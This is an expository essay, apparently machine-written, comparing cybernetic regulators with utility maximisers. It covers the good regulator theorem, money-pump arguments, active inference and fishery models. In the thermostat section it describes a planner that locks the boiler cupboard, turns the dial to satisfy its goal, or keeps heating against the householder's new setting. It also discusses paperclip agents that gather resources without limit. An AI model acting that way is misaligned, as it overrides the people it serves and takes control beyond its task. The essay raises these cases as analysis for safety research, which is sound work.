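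The observer can now sort the set by the state of the thermostat. Whenever the boiler is on, the room is at 19 or 20, so the observer attributes that belief to the thermostat. When the boiler is off, the attributed belief is that the room is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a sensible person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 19 or 20 and left the boiler on would expect 20 or 21 next, and if she then read 21, she would conclude that the room was at 21. The thermostat switches off at that reading, but the observer attributes to it only the vaguer belief "20 or 21". Virgo and colleagues allow for this by letting the imagined reasoner forget details, as long as she never rules out a possibility that her evidence leaves open.

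Their theorem, which applies to a framework without randomness, states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The theorem also covers an animal that regulates only its own body temperature, and the beliefs attributed to the animal are still about its environment.

But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open just by being there. It has only one state, so an observer can credit it with only one belief, which never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects is at the other extreme, and the beliefs attributed to her would change with what she finds out. Virgo and colleagues expect many interesting systems to lie in between, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always start by building a model.

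They also acknowledge that the observer chooses where the agent ends, what it is trying to do, and which closed set explains its success. Apart from a technical convention about which moves first, their definitions treat agent and environment alike, so one could describe the room as regulating the thermostat. The homeostat allows the same freedom, since any of its units could be the organism. This freedom also means the theorem gives no reason to think a regulator represents its surroundings more richly than a doorstop does.

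### Agents that can pursue many goals

A stronger conclusion requires assuming more about what the agent can do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can pursue many different goals, including long sequences of subgoals. It proves that one can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from how such an agent would act for each goal.

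The proof relies on the idea that a competent agent's choices reveal what it can expect to happen. In one example, a maintenance robot has to get a machine repaired, either by carrying out a series of repairs itself or by finding an engineer. If the robot is good at its job, its choice indicates which option is more likely to succeed. The proof uses a set of carefully designed either-or goals like this one to narrow down one probability after another.

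Let P be a transition probability, n the greatest number of subgoals that the agent can handle in sequence, and δ its maximum failure rate, so that its chance of reaching any goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Then the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a door opens half the time when the robot pushes it. If the robot handles sequences of 51 subgoals as well as possible, an observer can work out this probability to within 0.1. With 5,001 subgoals, the error is at most 0.01. If the robot were only half as successful as the best possible one on sequences of 51 subgoals, the error could be up to about 0.14.

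Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

They also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the very next state doesn't need such a model. Nor does the theorem apply to the thermostat, which does only one job. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine discusses, concerned agents that adapt to changes in their environment. The new paper argues that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. So the case for an inner model gets stronger as an agent becomes more versatile.

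The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of the environment, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change. In the homeostat, by contrast, each unit's environment may rewire itself at any moment. Richens and colleagues also stress that they have shown only that the information is present in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Even an accurate model doesn't determine how an agent will treat what it models, since the same knowledge of a forest is useful for protecting it and for clearing it.

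### When the coupling comes first

All these results start with an agent and an environment and then connect them. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela started instead with how a living thing keeps itself in existence. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it continually makes its own parts. A cell, for example, makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues note that on this view organisms regulate variables such as temperature and also maintain their own organisation, which is hard to describe mathematically.

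Maturana and Varela used the term "structural coupling" for the fit that develops when an organism and its surroundings repeatedly trigger changes in each other. An outside event can trigger a change in the organism, but the organism's structure determines what that change will be. Likewise, the structure of the surroundings determines how they change in response to the organism. For example, people who cross a meadow by the same route every day wear a path into it, and the path then guides where they walk.

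The coupling between agent and environment is mutual, so it doesn't by itself make either one the agent. *Defining Agency* (2009), by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, proposes three further conditions: an agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, it must modulate its coupling with them, and it must do so according to its own norms, which come from its need to sustain itself. A bacterium that swims towards sugar qualifies because it changes its own exposure to the sugar and depends on doing so to survive. A thermostat also modulates its coupling with the room, but it doesn't qualify, because it doesn't sustain itself by keeping the room warm.

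This answers the complaint from Jonas and Nahas that cybernetics confuses having a purpose with serving one. But it does little to support the hope that a relational view of agency will stop the environment from being a resource. If the norm is the bacterium's own survival, the sugar still matters to it as food.

Philip Agre and Ian Horswill described a different kind of dependence in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997). A "lifeworld" is an environment and the conventions that agents maintain in it through their everyday activity. Their main example was Toast, a program that cooks in a simulated kitchen. They showed that versions with very different control structures did much the same thing, because some versions kept track of the task through the positions and states of objects in the kitchen.

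For instance, a cook might always put untoasted bread to the left of the toaster and finished slices to the right. She can then look to see which slices she has done instead of having to remember, but only as long as everyone follows the convention. If a guest tidies the bread into one pile, the cook is in the same position as the homeostat when Ashby removed the glass fibre. She therefore has a reason to maintain the arrangement as well as use it.

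### Optimisation without an agent

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) does not divide a system into agent and environment. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. Builders, bricks and a building site together form such a system. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back. Another example is a computer that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer.

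Flint treats the division between the part of a system that optimises and the part being optimised as a matter of degree. A robot that moves a vase is easy to tell apart from the vase, and a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it take the vase somewhere else. A tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and often even from a stump, but no part of the tree does the optimising on its own. Even its DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell, and the cell depends on the tree to collect water and energy. Flint similarly thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a person's liver is optimising for money, even if the person couldn't earn any without it.

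Flint includes the soil in the system, so we can't call it a resource outside the agent. But this makes no practical difference to the soil, because the target is a full-grown tree and the definition doesn't require the ground to be fertile afterwards.

Critics have also found the definition too broad. In a review published with the essay, one critic points out that the definition is essentially the mathematical concept of an attractor, a set of states towards which a system tends. The reviewer thinks an agent must also be able to learn, so that it can succeed in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that condition, a theory of dangerous optimisers would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different remedies. *Defining optimization* reports that researchers who study the foundations of agency have not yet agreed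 on a formal definition.

Flint's definition excludes rolling billiard balls because they have no target. If someone moves one, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. It also excludes a satellite, which stays in its new orbit if someone nudges it. Flint excludes the universe as a whole too, or at most counts it as an extremely weak case. The universe tends towards disorder, but nearly all its possible configurations are already disordered, so the target is hardly smaller than the range of starting points.

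Daniel Filan pointed out that some definitions of optimisation would absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimiser because it keeps water in a bottle. Like the doorstop, the cap is a good regulator by Virgo and colleagues' definition, because the water starts inside and stays there. Flint's definition excludes the cap because a drop that gets out has no tendency to go back in.

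## Can each view be rewritten as the other?

A utility function can describe a thermostat set to 20°C. Let x be the room's temperature, r the set point, and

U(x) = −(x − r)²

The utility is highest, at 0, when the room is at exactly 20 degrees. It is −4 at 18 or 22 degrees and −9 at 17 or 23, so too much warmth is as bad as too little. A thermostat that keeps the room near 20 does roughly what a maximiser of this function would do. A maximiser can also be rewritten as a regulator. Each translation reproduces a system's behaviour in a particular setting, but much of the dispute is about what happens in other settings, so the translations don't show that the two views differ only in notation.

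### A thermostat as a maximiser

Control engineers often derive a regulator from a utility function. They write down a cost function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed, and calculate the control rule that minimizes it. The best-understood case is linear-quadratic control, in which the system responds in proportion to what the controller does and the cost is a sum of squares.

Suppose a room is so well insulated that its temperature changes only when someone heats or cools it. Let e = x − r be the gap between the room's temperature x and the set point r, and let u be the number of degrees the controller adds in one step (negative for cooling). The next gap is then e + u. Each step adds a penalty of e² + ρu², where a larger ρ penalizes heating and cooling more. The goal is to minimize the total penalty over all future steps.

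Suppose that this lowest total, starting from a gap of e, is Pe² for some number P. Then P has to satisfy

Pe² = [the lowest figure, over all u, for e² + ρu² + P(e + u)²]

The lowest figure occurs at u = −Pe / (ρ + P), and putting this back into the equation gives P² = P + ρ. If ρ is 2, P is also 2, and the best rule is

u = −e / 2

The controller should measure the gap and close half of it at each step. A room at 18 degrees goes to 19, then 19.5, then 19.75, at a total cost of 8. Closing the whole gap at once would cost 12, because a large burst of heating adds a lot to the cost. Closing a third of it at each step would cost 8.8, because the room stays cold for longer. Random draughts that average out to zero don't change the rule, because they add the same amount to the expected cost whatever the controller does.

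So a calculation that covers the entire future produces a device that reacts only to the present error. The finished controller contains a sensor and a component that multiplies by a half, but not the utility function the engineer used to design it.

### Why some utility function always fits

The quadratic function is informative about the thermostat because it is short, depends on one variable, and predicts how the controller will respond to gaps that nobody has tried yet. The claim that a system maximises *some* utility function is not informative at all. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) shows this with a trader who seems to be a clear counterexample.

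Like Levine's agent with circular preferences, the trader pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. No utility function over fruit and vegetables alone can fit these trades, but one that also depends on time can. If the trader ranks a banana above an apple at time 1, a carrot above a banana at time 2, and an apple above a carrot at time 3, he made the best choice at every step. Any system can be described as a perfect maximiser in the same way, using a utility function that gives a positive score to each thing it actually does and zero to everything else.

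Bales concludes that we learn nothing about a future AI system's behaviour from being told only that it maximises expected utility. The claim becomes informative only if we also restrict the utilities and the probabilities. We could, for example, require a simple utility function like the thermostat's, which fits on one line, rather than one like the trader's, which is as long as the list of his trades.

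The argument about resources therefore depends on what the utility function scores. The chess robot and the Bit Universe had utility functions that scored states of the world, and resources helped to bring about the high-scoring states. A system scored for making certain movements has no reason to gather more than those movements require. Calling a regulator a maximiser thus doesn't show whether it will exploit its surroundings.

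### Do capable agents have to be maximisers?

Some AI safety researchers have argued that competition will turn capable agents into maximisers in a more demanding sense. The argument relies on money pumps, sequences of trades that exploit an agent's preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes victims who can foresee every offer, yet still spend money to get something that would have cost them nothing to keep. Bales sets out a version inspired by Omohundro and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which goes roughly as follows.

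1. If an agent's preferences violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a certain loss.
2. People will put great effort into making advanced AI systems competent, and a competent system will not accept such losses.
3. So the preferences of advanced AI systems will meet all four conditions.
4. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, these systems will behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

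The conditions are transitivity, continuity, independence and completeness. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the gambles are otherwise identical. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Economists have long doubted that rational people must meet this condition.

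Being unable to decide is different from being indifferent. Suppose the owner of an oak wood can't decide between the wood and a river meadow. If she were exactly indifferent, any small improvement to the wood, such as a new fence, would make her prefer the wood to the meadow. If she likes the fence but still can't decide, her preferences are incomplete.

The money pump against her starts when she owns the wood with its new fence. Someone offers her the meadow in exchange, and she may accept because she has no preference between the two. The same person then offers her the wood without the fence in exchange for the meadow, and again she may accept. She now has a worse version of what she started with, though she could have kept the fence by not trading.

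This pump works only if she ignores what she has already given up. She can protect herself by never choosing anything she considers worse than an option she has previously turned down. She turned down the fenced wood, so she refuses the unfenced wood and keeps the meadow. This rule never makes her act against a preference, because she has no preference between the meadow and the unfenced wood.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) makes the more general objection that AI safety researchers often write as if mathematicians had proved that an agent must either behave like a maximiser or pursue strategies worse than others available to it. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to agents that meet its conditions. The claim that other agents pursue worse strategies comes from money-pump arguments, which the paper says rest on an assumption that is probably false.

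A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* found completeness quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system without it. The request is fair, because the owner's rule shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the money pump, but not that anyone would build or train such an agent.

Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour. An owner who takes the meadow and then refuses the unfenced wood behaves just like someone who ranks the meadow higher. But on another occasion she might start with the meadow and accept the unfenced wood, since she hasn't turned down anything better. No utility function defined only on what she owns can fit both occasions. One that takes her whole history into account can, but a function of that kind can be found to fit any behaviour.

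Bales thinks the weakest part of step 1 is continuity, the condition that the wood's owner violated when she refused to accept any risk to the wood, however small. Bales notes that nobody has found a money pump against such an agent. The closest thing is that she will pay a penny to remove a risk of 10 per cent, or 0.1 per cent, or any other size, however small. This may be unwise, but it isn't a certain loss, because she gets something she values each time. The earlier claim that a maximiser would trade anything it values on some terms depended on continuity, so money pumps give little reason to expect that capable agents will be willing to trade everything they value.

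Bales also doubts step 2. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks X above Y above Z, Bob ranks Y above Z above X, and Carol ranks Z above X above Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Companies survive this, presumably because few people can exploit it or because voting has other advantages. Meeting the conditions also offers limited protection, because a swindler can still lie to or threaten a perfect maximiser.

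Making a system immune to money pumps also takes computing power and effort, and that effort might be more useful elsewhere, such as in improving the system's understanding of the stock market. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer to meeting the conditions than people do, possibly because more complicated preferences are harder to keep consistent.

Bales concludes with the weaker claim that these pressures will push AI systems some way towards behaving like maximisers, especially where someone is likely to exploit them. That seems about right, and it leaves plenty of room for capable agents that are not maximisers.

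### A maximiser as a regulator

Active inference, the theory behind Levine's "active predictor", provides a translation in the other direction. It represents what the agent expects and prefers as a probability distribution over observations, which serves the same function as Powers's reference signal. When observations don't match this distribution, the agent can either revise its beliefs or change the world, and its goals are the beliefs it holds too firmly to revise.

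If P(o) is the preferred probability of an observation o, the logarithm log P(o) can serve as its utility. Suppose the preferred temperatures form a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation σ. Then

log P(x) = −(x − r)² / 2σ² + a constant

This is the same quadratic utility as the thermostat's. The mean is the set point, and σ determines how much deviation the agent tolerates. A gap of 2 degrees lowers utility by 2 units if σ is 1, but by only about 0.22 if σ is 3.

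One can also start from a utility function U on a finite list of outcomes and define

P(o) = e^U(o) / [the sum of e^U for every outcome]

An outcome with one more unit of utility then has a preferred probability about 2.7 times as high.

The agent chooses between actions by their expected free energy G, where lower is better. In one common version,

G(a) = −[expected log P(o)] − [expected information gain]

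The first term measures how well the agent expects its observations to satisfy its preferences. The second measures how much it expects those observations to change its beliefs about what it can't see directly. If an agent thinks food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a signal that reveals which side it is on has an information gain of log 2, or about 0.69. The agent values this as much as replacing one observation with another that has twice the preferred probability.

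Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, also write expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is how much the course of events the agent predicts differs from the one it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew what was happening. They compare a preference for low ambiguity to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where it is easy to see whether they are there. Such a preference describes human behavior well, but it is a poor guide to where to search if the keys are probably somewhere else.

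Leaving out the information term reduces the choice to maximising expected log P(o). Some AI researchers therefore describe expected utility as a special case of active inference, and Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, repeat that the theory subsumes classical utility maximisation. Da Costa and colleagues claim that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their physical assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with *some* implicit predictions and preferences. The word "some" deserves the same suspicion here as it did for utility functions.

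### Does one theory contain the other?

Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, tests the claim on cases that supporters of active inference had used to show the advantages of their approach. In one case, an agent stands at the fork of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds a reward worth 1 and the other a punishment worth −1, but the agent doesn't know which arm holds the reward. A cue at the foot of the maze would reveal this, but the agent has only two moves.

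Supporters had claimed that a utility maximiser places no value on information, so it has no reason to visit the cue and does badly. Kuhn replies that a maximiser only has to compare whole plans. If it can't leave an arm after entering it, choosing an arm without visiting the cue is worth 0 on average, while visiting the cue first guarantees a reward of 1. The maximiser therefore goes to the cue, because the information increases its expected reward.

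In another version of the maze, the agent can leave the wrong arm and its rewards add up. Gambling then yields a total of 2 if it guesses correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and visiting the cue yields 1. The averages are equal, so an agent whose utility is the total reward has no preference, but an active inference agent goes to the cue. Economists have long used utility functions that rise more slowly as rewards grow. An agent whose utility is the square root of the total reward also goes to the cue, because gambling is worth half of √2, or about 0.71, on average and visiting the cue is worth 1.

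Kuhn also describes a paraglider who can climb either of two mountains. The first is 1 km high, and she has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the top. The second is 1.5 km high, with a 40 per cent chance. If she fails, she lands in a chasm at height 0. The average height is 0.6 km for both, and the two gambles are equally unpredictable, so an active inference agent with preferences based directly on height is indifferent. A cautious maximiser with a square-root utility prefers the lower mountain, because its average utility is 0.6, compared with about 0.49 for the higher one.

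An active inference agent could make the same choice as the cautious paraglider if its preferred distribution were based on the square root of height instead. But this gives the agent its own utility function, which active inference was supposed to explain. Kuhn thinks that letting each agent have its own utility function fits badly with the aim of deriving behaviour from physics.

Kuhn then builds a bridge between the theories by limiting how much a utility maximiser can deliberate. Let P now be the distribution of outcomes that the agent starts from, and Q the distribution that it reaches by deliberating. It maximises

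[expected utility under Q] − (1/β) × D(Q‖P)

where D(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P, and a larger β makes deliberation cheaper. If the agent can see the whole state of its environment, Kuhn finds that it acts just as an active inference agent would. If some of the state is hidden, the two objectives differ by one term, which gives the bounded maximiser extra credit for keeping its possible observations varied.

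This comparison is useful, but part of the agreement is stipulated. Kuhn treats the distribution that solves the bounded agent's problem as the agent's preference, and assumes that this preference doesn't depend on the action taken. The theories coincide under these assumptions, but the result doesn't show that one contains the other.

One remaining technical objection is that multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change an ordinary maximiser's choices, but in active inference it changes how much weight the agent gives its preferences relative to information. The translation therefore needs a scale that utility theory doesn't provide. Kuhn adds that researchers still disagree about which objective follows from active inference's first principles. Others object that active inference has no good way to represent competing goals within one agent.

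Active inference can also be hard to test. Wilson and colleagues write that if an agent of this kind behaves oddly, the fault lies in its beliefs, preferences or assumptions, never in how it decides. They think we should judge agency by examining the internal chain from beliefs and preferences to a choice of action. That is sensible, because researchers can always adjust the agent's beliefs and preferences to fit its behaviour, so behaviour alone could hardly count against the theory.

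Rewriting a maximiser as a regulator doesn't make it moderate either. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips, up to a maximum of 100. The formula gives a preferred distribution with 63 per cent of the probability on 100 paperclips and 23 per cent on 99. The agent "expects" nearly as many paperclips as possible and finds any smaller number surprising. Its set point is the maximum, so no number of paperclips is too many. If there is no maximum, the sum in the formula is infinite and the preferred distribution doesn't exist.

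### Goals with an environment built in

Both translations keep the goal separate from the environment, which the 1943 definition of a goal avoided. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) combine the goal and the environment in a single mathematical object called a teleo-environment. They were inspired not by cybernetics but by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals is an optional way of understanding its behaviour.

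The definition starts with a policy, which receives sensor readings and produces actions. A teleo-environment receives the actions and produces the sensor readings, along with a second signal that is either "success" or "nothing" at each step. The policy never receives this second signal. A policy is optimal for the teleo-environment if no other policy is more likely to bring about success at least once.

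*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) formally couples the policy and the teleo-environment into one process. At each step, both produce their outputs simultaneously, and then each changes in response to what has happened. The chance of success is a property of this joint process. Changing what counts as success means changing the teleo-environment itself, whereas in a Markov decision process one can replace the reward function and keep the same environment.

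This makes the relational idea of a goal precise enough to prove theorems about. The main theorem is that a policy is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random, exactly when it is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment. Any deterministic policy is the only optimal one in a world where the agent has some chance of success as long as it follows that policy exactly, and loses all chance forever if it departs from it once. Conversely, a policy that chooses at random is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, the policies that make it up are optimal too, and therefore the mixture isn't the only optimal policy.

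McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It implies that no special pattern of behaviour separates agents from other things, because a rock also has a teleo-environment for which it is uniquely optimal. They say they can't yet tell which of the many possible descriptions of a system is better or more natural.

They suspect that the answer lies in limits on what real systems can remember and compute. Such limits do change the theorem, because the best policy for an agent without memory can be random. In the absent-minded driver puzzle, a man has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never turns off, he misses both. His best policy is to turn off with a probability of one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

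Another result shows how closely this framework connects goals and beliefs. Suppose a woman wants a message to reach her brother at least once. She has left a note in his flat, and there is a 90 per cent chance that he has found it. If he has, he is at home, and if he hasn't, he is still at the office. She has time for one phone call. She should ring the office, even though he is probably at home, because a call to the flat could reach him only if he already had the message.

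So she does best to act as if the note had failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after each step it is optimal for an updated one, which accounts for what the agent has sensed and done and assumes that success hasn't happened yet. They call this update "value-laden filtering". It resembles Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating probabilities on new evidence, but it also depends on the goal.

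The environment in the definition is the one an observer attributes to the agent, which may differ from the real one. The framework leaves out the real environment. It can therefore account for a search for a missing pin, because the attributed environment can contain a pin even if the room doesn't. But a goal defined this way doesn't tie the agent to its actual surroundings or give it a reason to look after them.

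### A thermostat and a planner with the same utility

These translations preserve behaviour in a fixed setting, but they can lose differences between controllers. Suppose the well-insulated room could have either of two controllers. One is a fixed device that measures the gap and closes half of it. The other stores the cost function e² + 2u² and a model of the house, and before each step it searches for the plan that minimizes that function. Both fit the same quadratic utility, and on an ordinary evening nobody could tell them apart by watching the temperature.

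Suppose that something changes while the room is at 18 degrees and that the planner's model includes the change. The table gives the temperature after each of the next three steps.

| Change | Fixed device | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19, 19.5, 19.75 | 19, 19.5, 19.75 |
| The price of heating trebles | 19, 19.5, 19.75 | 18.67, 19.11, 19.41 |
| The controller can open a door to a warm kitchen | 19, 19.5, 19.75 | 20, 20, 20 |
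| Someone swaps the wires for heating and cooling | 17, 15.5, 13.25 | 19, 19.5, 19.75 |

When heating costs three times as much, the best rule closes only a third of the gap at each step, so the same evening costs 12 with the planner and about 13.3 with the device.

Opening the door costs 3 and brings the room to 20 degrees at once. Including the cost of the initial gap, the total is 7, compared with 8 for heating the room gradually, so the planner opens the door. The device cannot consider that option. The new option could also be a spare gas tank or a lock on the boiler cupboard, and even a planner with a bounded goal can have reason to choose those.

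Swapping the wires is a version of Levine's air-conditioner test, and the device fails it. The planner passes only because its model includes the swap. Without that information, it would have made the same mistake, at least until it learned from the result.

The formula −(x − r)² also doesn't specify where the agent ends and its environment begins. The fixed device follows the dial but can't turn it. Suppose the planner can turn it. If r is whatever the dial shows and the room is at 18 degrees, the easiest plan is to turn the dial down to 18, which makes x equal r without any heating. If r is fixed at 20, the planner will keep heating the room to 20 even after the householder turns the dial down to 18.

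## Do regulators exploit their environments too?

A planner that only has to keep a room at 20 degrees can still have reason to take a spare gas tank or lock the boiler cupboard. Critics of the utility view therefore can't assume that regulators treat their surroundings better than maximisers do. A fishery is a good test case because fish grow back, so an owner can either live off them indefinitely or use them up.

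### One bay, several owners

Suppose a bay holds S tonnes of fish, and that without fishing the stock grows each year by

G(S) = 0.1 × S × (1 − S/1000)

A small stock of fish in the bay grows by nearly 10 per cent a year. Growth slows as the bay fills, and it stops at 1,000 tonnes. The stock adds the most fish, 25 tonnes a year, when it is at 500 tonnes. A single owner controls the bay, sells every tonne at the same price and pays nothing to catch it. The bay holds 500 tonnes when she takes over.

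Suppose she maximises profit and discounts at 2 per cent a year, the interest she could earn at a bank. Catching the annual growth of 25 tonnes for ever is worth as much to her as selling 25/0.02 = 1,250 tonnes today. She does better by catching 100 tonnes now and then the annual growth of the remaining 400 tonnes. That growth is 24 tonnes a year, so this plan is worth 100 + 24/0.02 = 1,300 tonnes.

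To find the best stock, she compares fish in the sea with money in the bank. An extra tonne of fish raises the stock's annual growth by

G′(S) = 0.1 × (1 − S/500)

She should keep reducing the stock while this figure is below 0.02. It reaches 0.02 at 400 tonnes, so she holds the stock there. At higher discount rates, she reduces the stock further.

| Discount rate | Stock she holds | Annual catch |
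|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 24 |
| 5% | 250 | 18.75 |
| 8% | 100 | 9 |
| 10% or more | 0 | 0 |

At an interest rate of 10 per cent, catching 25 tonnes a year for ever is worth only 250 tonnes today, while selling the whole stock is worth 500. The fish never grow faster than her money would, so she fishes the bay out.

In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, the mathematician Colin Clark (1973) worked out when killing off a species is the most profitable plan. Economists had noted that an owner who maximises each year's profit will conserve the stock if scarce fish are expensive to catch. Clark replied that it is more reasonable for an owner to maximise the present value of all future catches. He used the example of the blue whale, whose numbers he took to grow by about 10 per cent a year. In his model, whales get more expensive to catch as they get scarcer. But if even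 the last whales sell for more than they cost to catch, killing them all is the most profitable plan once the interest rate exceeds 21 per cent (because 1.1² = 1.21).

The costs make a large difference. Sinn (1982) points out that Clark himself stressed that extinction is optimal only under further conditions. Suppose that catching a tonne costs a fraction 200/S of its price, so that fishing stops being worthwhile when only 200 tonnes are left. A larger stock now makes every later catch cheaper, and the owner's rule becomes

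G′(S) + [200 × G(S)/S²] / (1 − 200/S) = the discount rate

At 2 per cent she holds about 537 tonnes, which is above the size at which the stock grows fastest. At 10 per cent she holds about 370 tonnes instead of none. She still values the fish only for the money, but she now keeps more of them because they are expensive to catch.

Falling returns from a large catch can protect fish stocks too. In *New insights from the canonical fisheries model*, Nævdal and Skonhoft (2018) assume that each extra tonne caught in a year brings in less than the one before, and that the cost of fishing doesn't depend on the size of the stock. They prove that if a small stock grows faster than the discount rate, there is always a stock level below which the owner should catch nothing, because the value of leaving one more fish in the sea rises without limit as the stock approaches zero. In *The Optimal Extinction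 of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979) found that when the discount rate is higher than that growth rate, extinction is optimal only if the initial stock is small.

The profit maximiser in the simple bay also stops fishing when the stock is low. If she discounts at 2 per cent and finds only 100 tonnes, she waits about 18 years for the stock to reach 400. In effect, she regulates the stock with a set point of 400 tonnes. But her set point depends on the interest rate, and would fall to zero if the rate rose to 10 per cent.

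Now suppose the owner is a regulator whose goal is to keep the stock at 500 tonnes. Each year she counts the fish and catches any excess over 500 tonnes, regardless of the interest rate. This gives her 25 tonnes a year indefinitely. If a disease kills 100 tonnes, she stops fishing for about four years and then resumes.

A third owner has promised a cannery 30 tonnes a year, and regulates the catch by sending out more boats when it is likely to fall short. This is negative feedback, just as the second owner's method is. But growth never exceeds 25 tonnes, so the stock shrinks by at least 5 tonnes a year, and the bay is empty after 51 years. Discounted at 2 per cent, his catches are worth about 964 tonnes sold at the start, compared with 1,250 for the second owner, so he destroys the fishery and still earns less.

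Even if he lowered his target to 25 tonnes, he could still empty the bay. In a normal year he would look exactly like the second owner. But if the disease left him with 400 tonnes, the stock would at first grow by only 24 tonnes a year while he kept catching 25, and the bay would be empty in 80 years. With a target of 20 tonnes, he wouldn't empty it as long as the stock never fell below about 276 tonnes.

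So which variable an agent regulates matters as much as whether it regulates at all. The same is true of what a maximiser values. If the first owner valued having a live tonne in the bay for a year at 2 per cent of its price, she would hold 500 tonnes at a discount rate of 2 per cent, just like the second owner. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, she would hold 100 tonnes instead of fishing the bay out.

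The second owner's restraint doesn't show that she cares about fish either. She may have chosen five hundred tonnes, half of what the bay would hold if nobody fished, because it gives the biggest steady catch. If so, the stock is a resource that she manages well.

### Reasons to take more control

The second owner's goal also leaves out everything in the bay except the fish. Suppose some seals arrive and eat 10 tonnes of fish a year. She can keep the stock at 500 by catching 15 tonnes instead of 25. But if the seals eat 30 tonnes, the stock shrinks even when she catches nothing, and she can hold it at 500 only by limiting how much they eat. In cybernetic terms the seals are a disturbance, and her goal gives her no reason to treat them differently from a disease that kills as many fish.

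Ashby's law of requisite variety makes this a general problem, because a regulator with too few responses for the disturbances it faces can't hold the outcome steady. It can acquire more responses, such as a hatchery, patrol boats or a licence to shoot seals. It can also reduce the number of disturbances, for example by removing the seals. Either way, it takes more control of its surroundings, although its goal is still 500 tonnes of fish.

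According to the POWER theorem, more options are useful across many possible goals. For a regulator, the goal stays the same and the disturbances vary, but more options are useful for a similar reason.

Unlike the chess robot's drive to acquire resources, this pressure has a limit, because once a regulator can cancel every disturbance, another response adds nothing. In practice, though, nobody has a complete list of disturbances, so a spare response nearly always has some value in case an unexpected one occurs. Whether the regulator acts on this depends on how it works. A thermostat can't buy a second boiler, but its owner or a planner with the same goal could.

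Doubt gives a capable agent another reason to want more resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one chapter of Bostrom's later book, describes his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. The agent can always doubt its count, so it always has a reason to check again.

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if there are ten paperclips and 0 otherwise, and it is 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded. If each new check halves the remaining doubt, the first adds 0.005 to its expected utility and the second adds 0.0025. The gains never reach zero, so if checking uses up nothing the agent values, it never has a reason to stop. If each check lowers its utility by 0.0001, it stops after six.

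The bounded goal therefore doesn't limit the agent's use of resources, because the agent always gains from being more certain that it has met the goal. The drawbacks of using more resources can limit that use, but only if the utility function includes them. If it leaves out the neighbours' loss of steel, the agent will see no drawback to taking their steel.

A simple regulator avoids the problem because it controls a perception, such as a thermostat's temperature reading. When the reading reaches the target of 20 degrees, the thermostat has no error left to correct, and its circuit doesn't represent any uncertainty about the reading. A lamp beside the sensor can therefore make it shut off the heating while the room is still cold. To prevent this, an engineer would add more sensors and a way to compare them, and would then have to decide how much certainty is enough.

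The second owner has this difficulty because nobody can count all her fish. A few survey boats are enough if her goal is an estimate within 20 tonnes of 500, but if she wants to be as sure as possible that the stock is exactly 500 tonnes, another boat would always help.

### A measure of control

Some researchers go further and treat control as a goal in itself. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, discusses it as a form of intrinsic motivation, a drive that comes from how an agent is built and doesn't depend on an outside reward. Kiefer also connects empowerment with the law of requisite variety.

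Let A be a sequence of actions and O a later observation. The information that each gives about the other is

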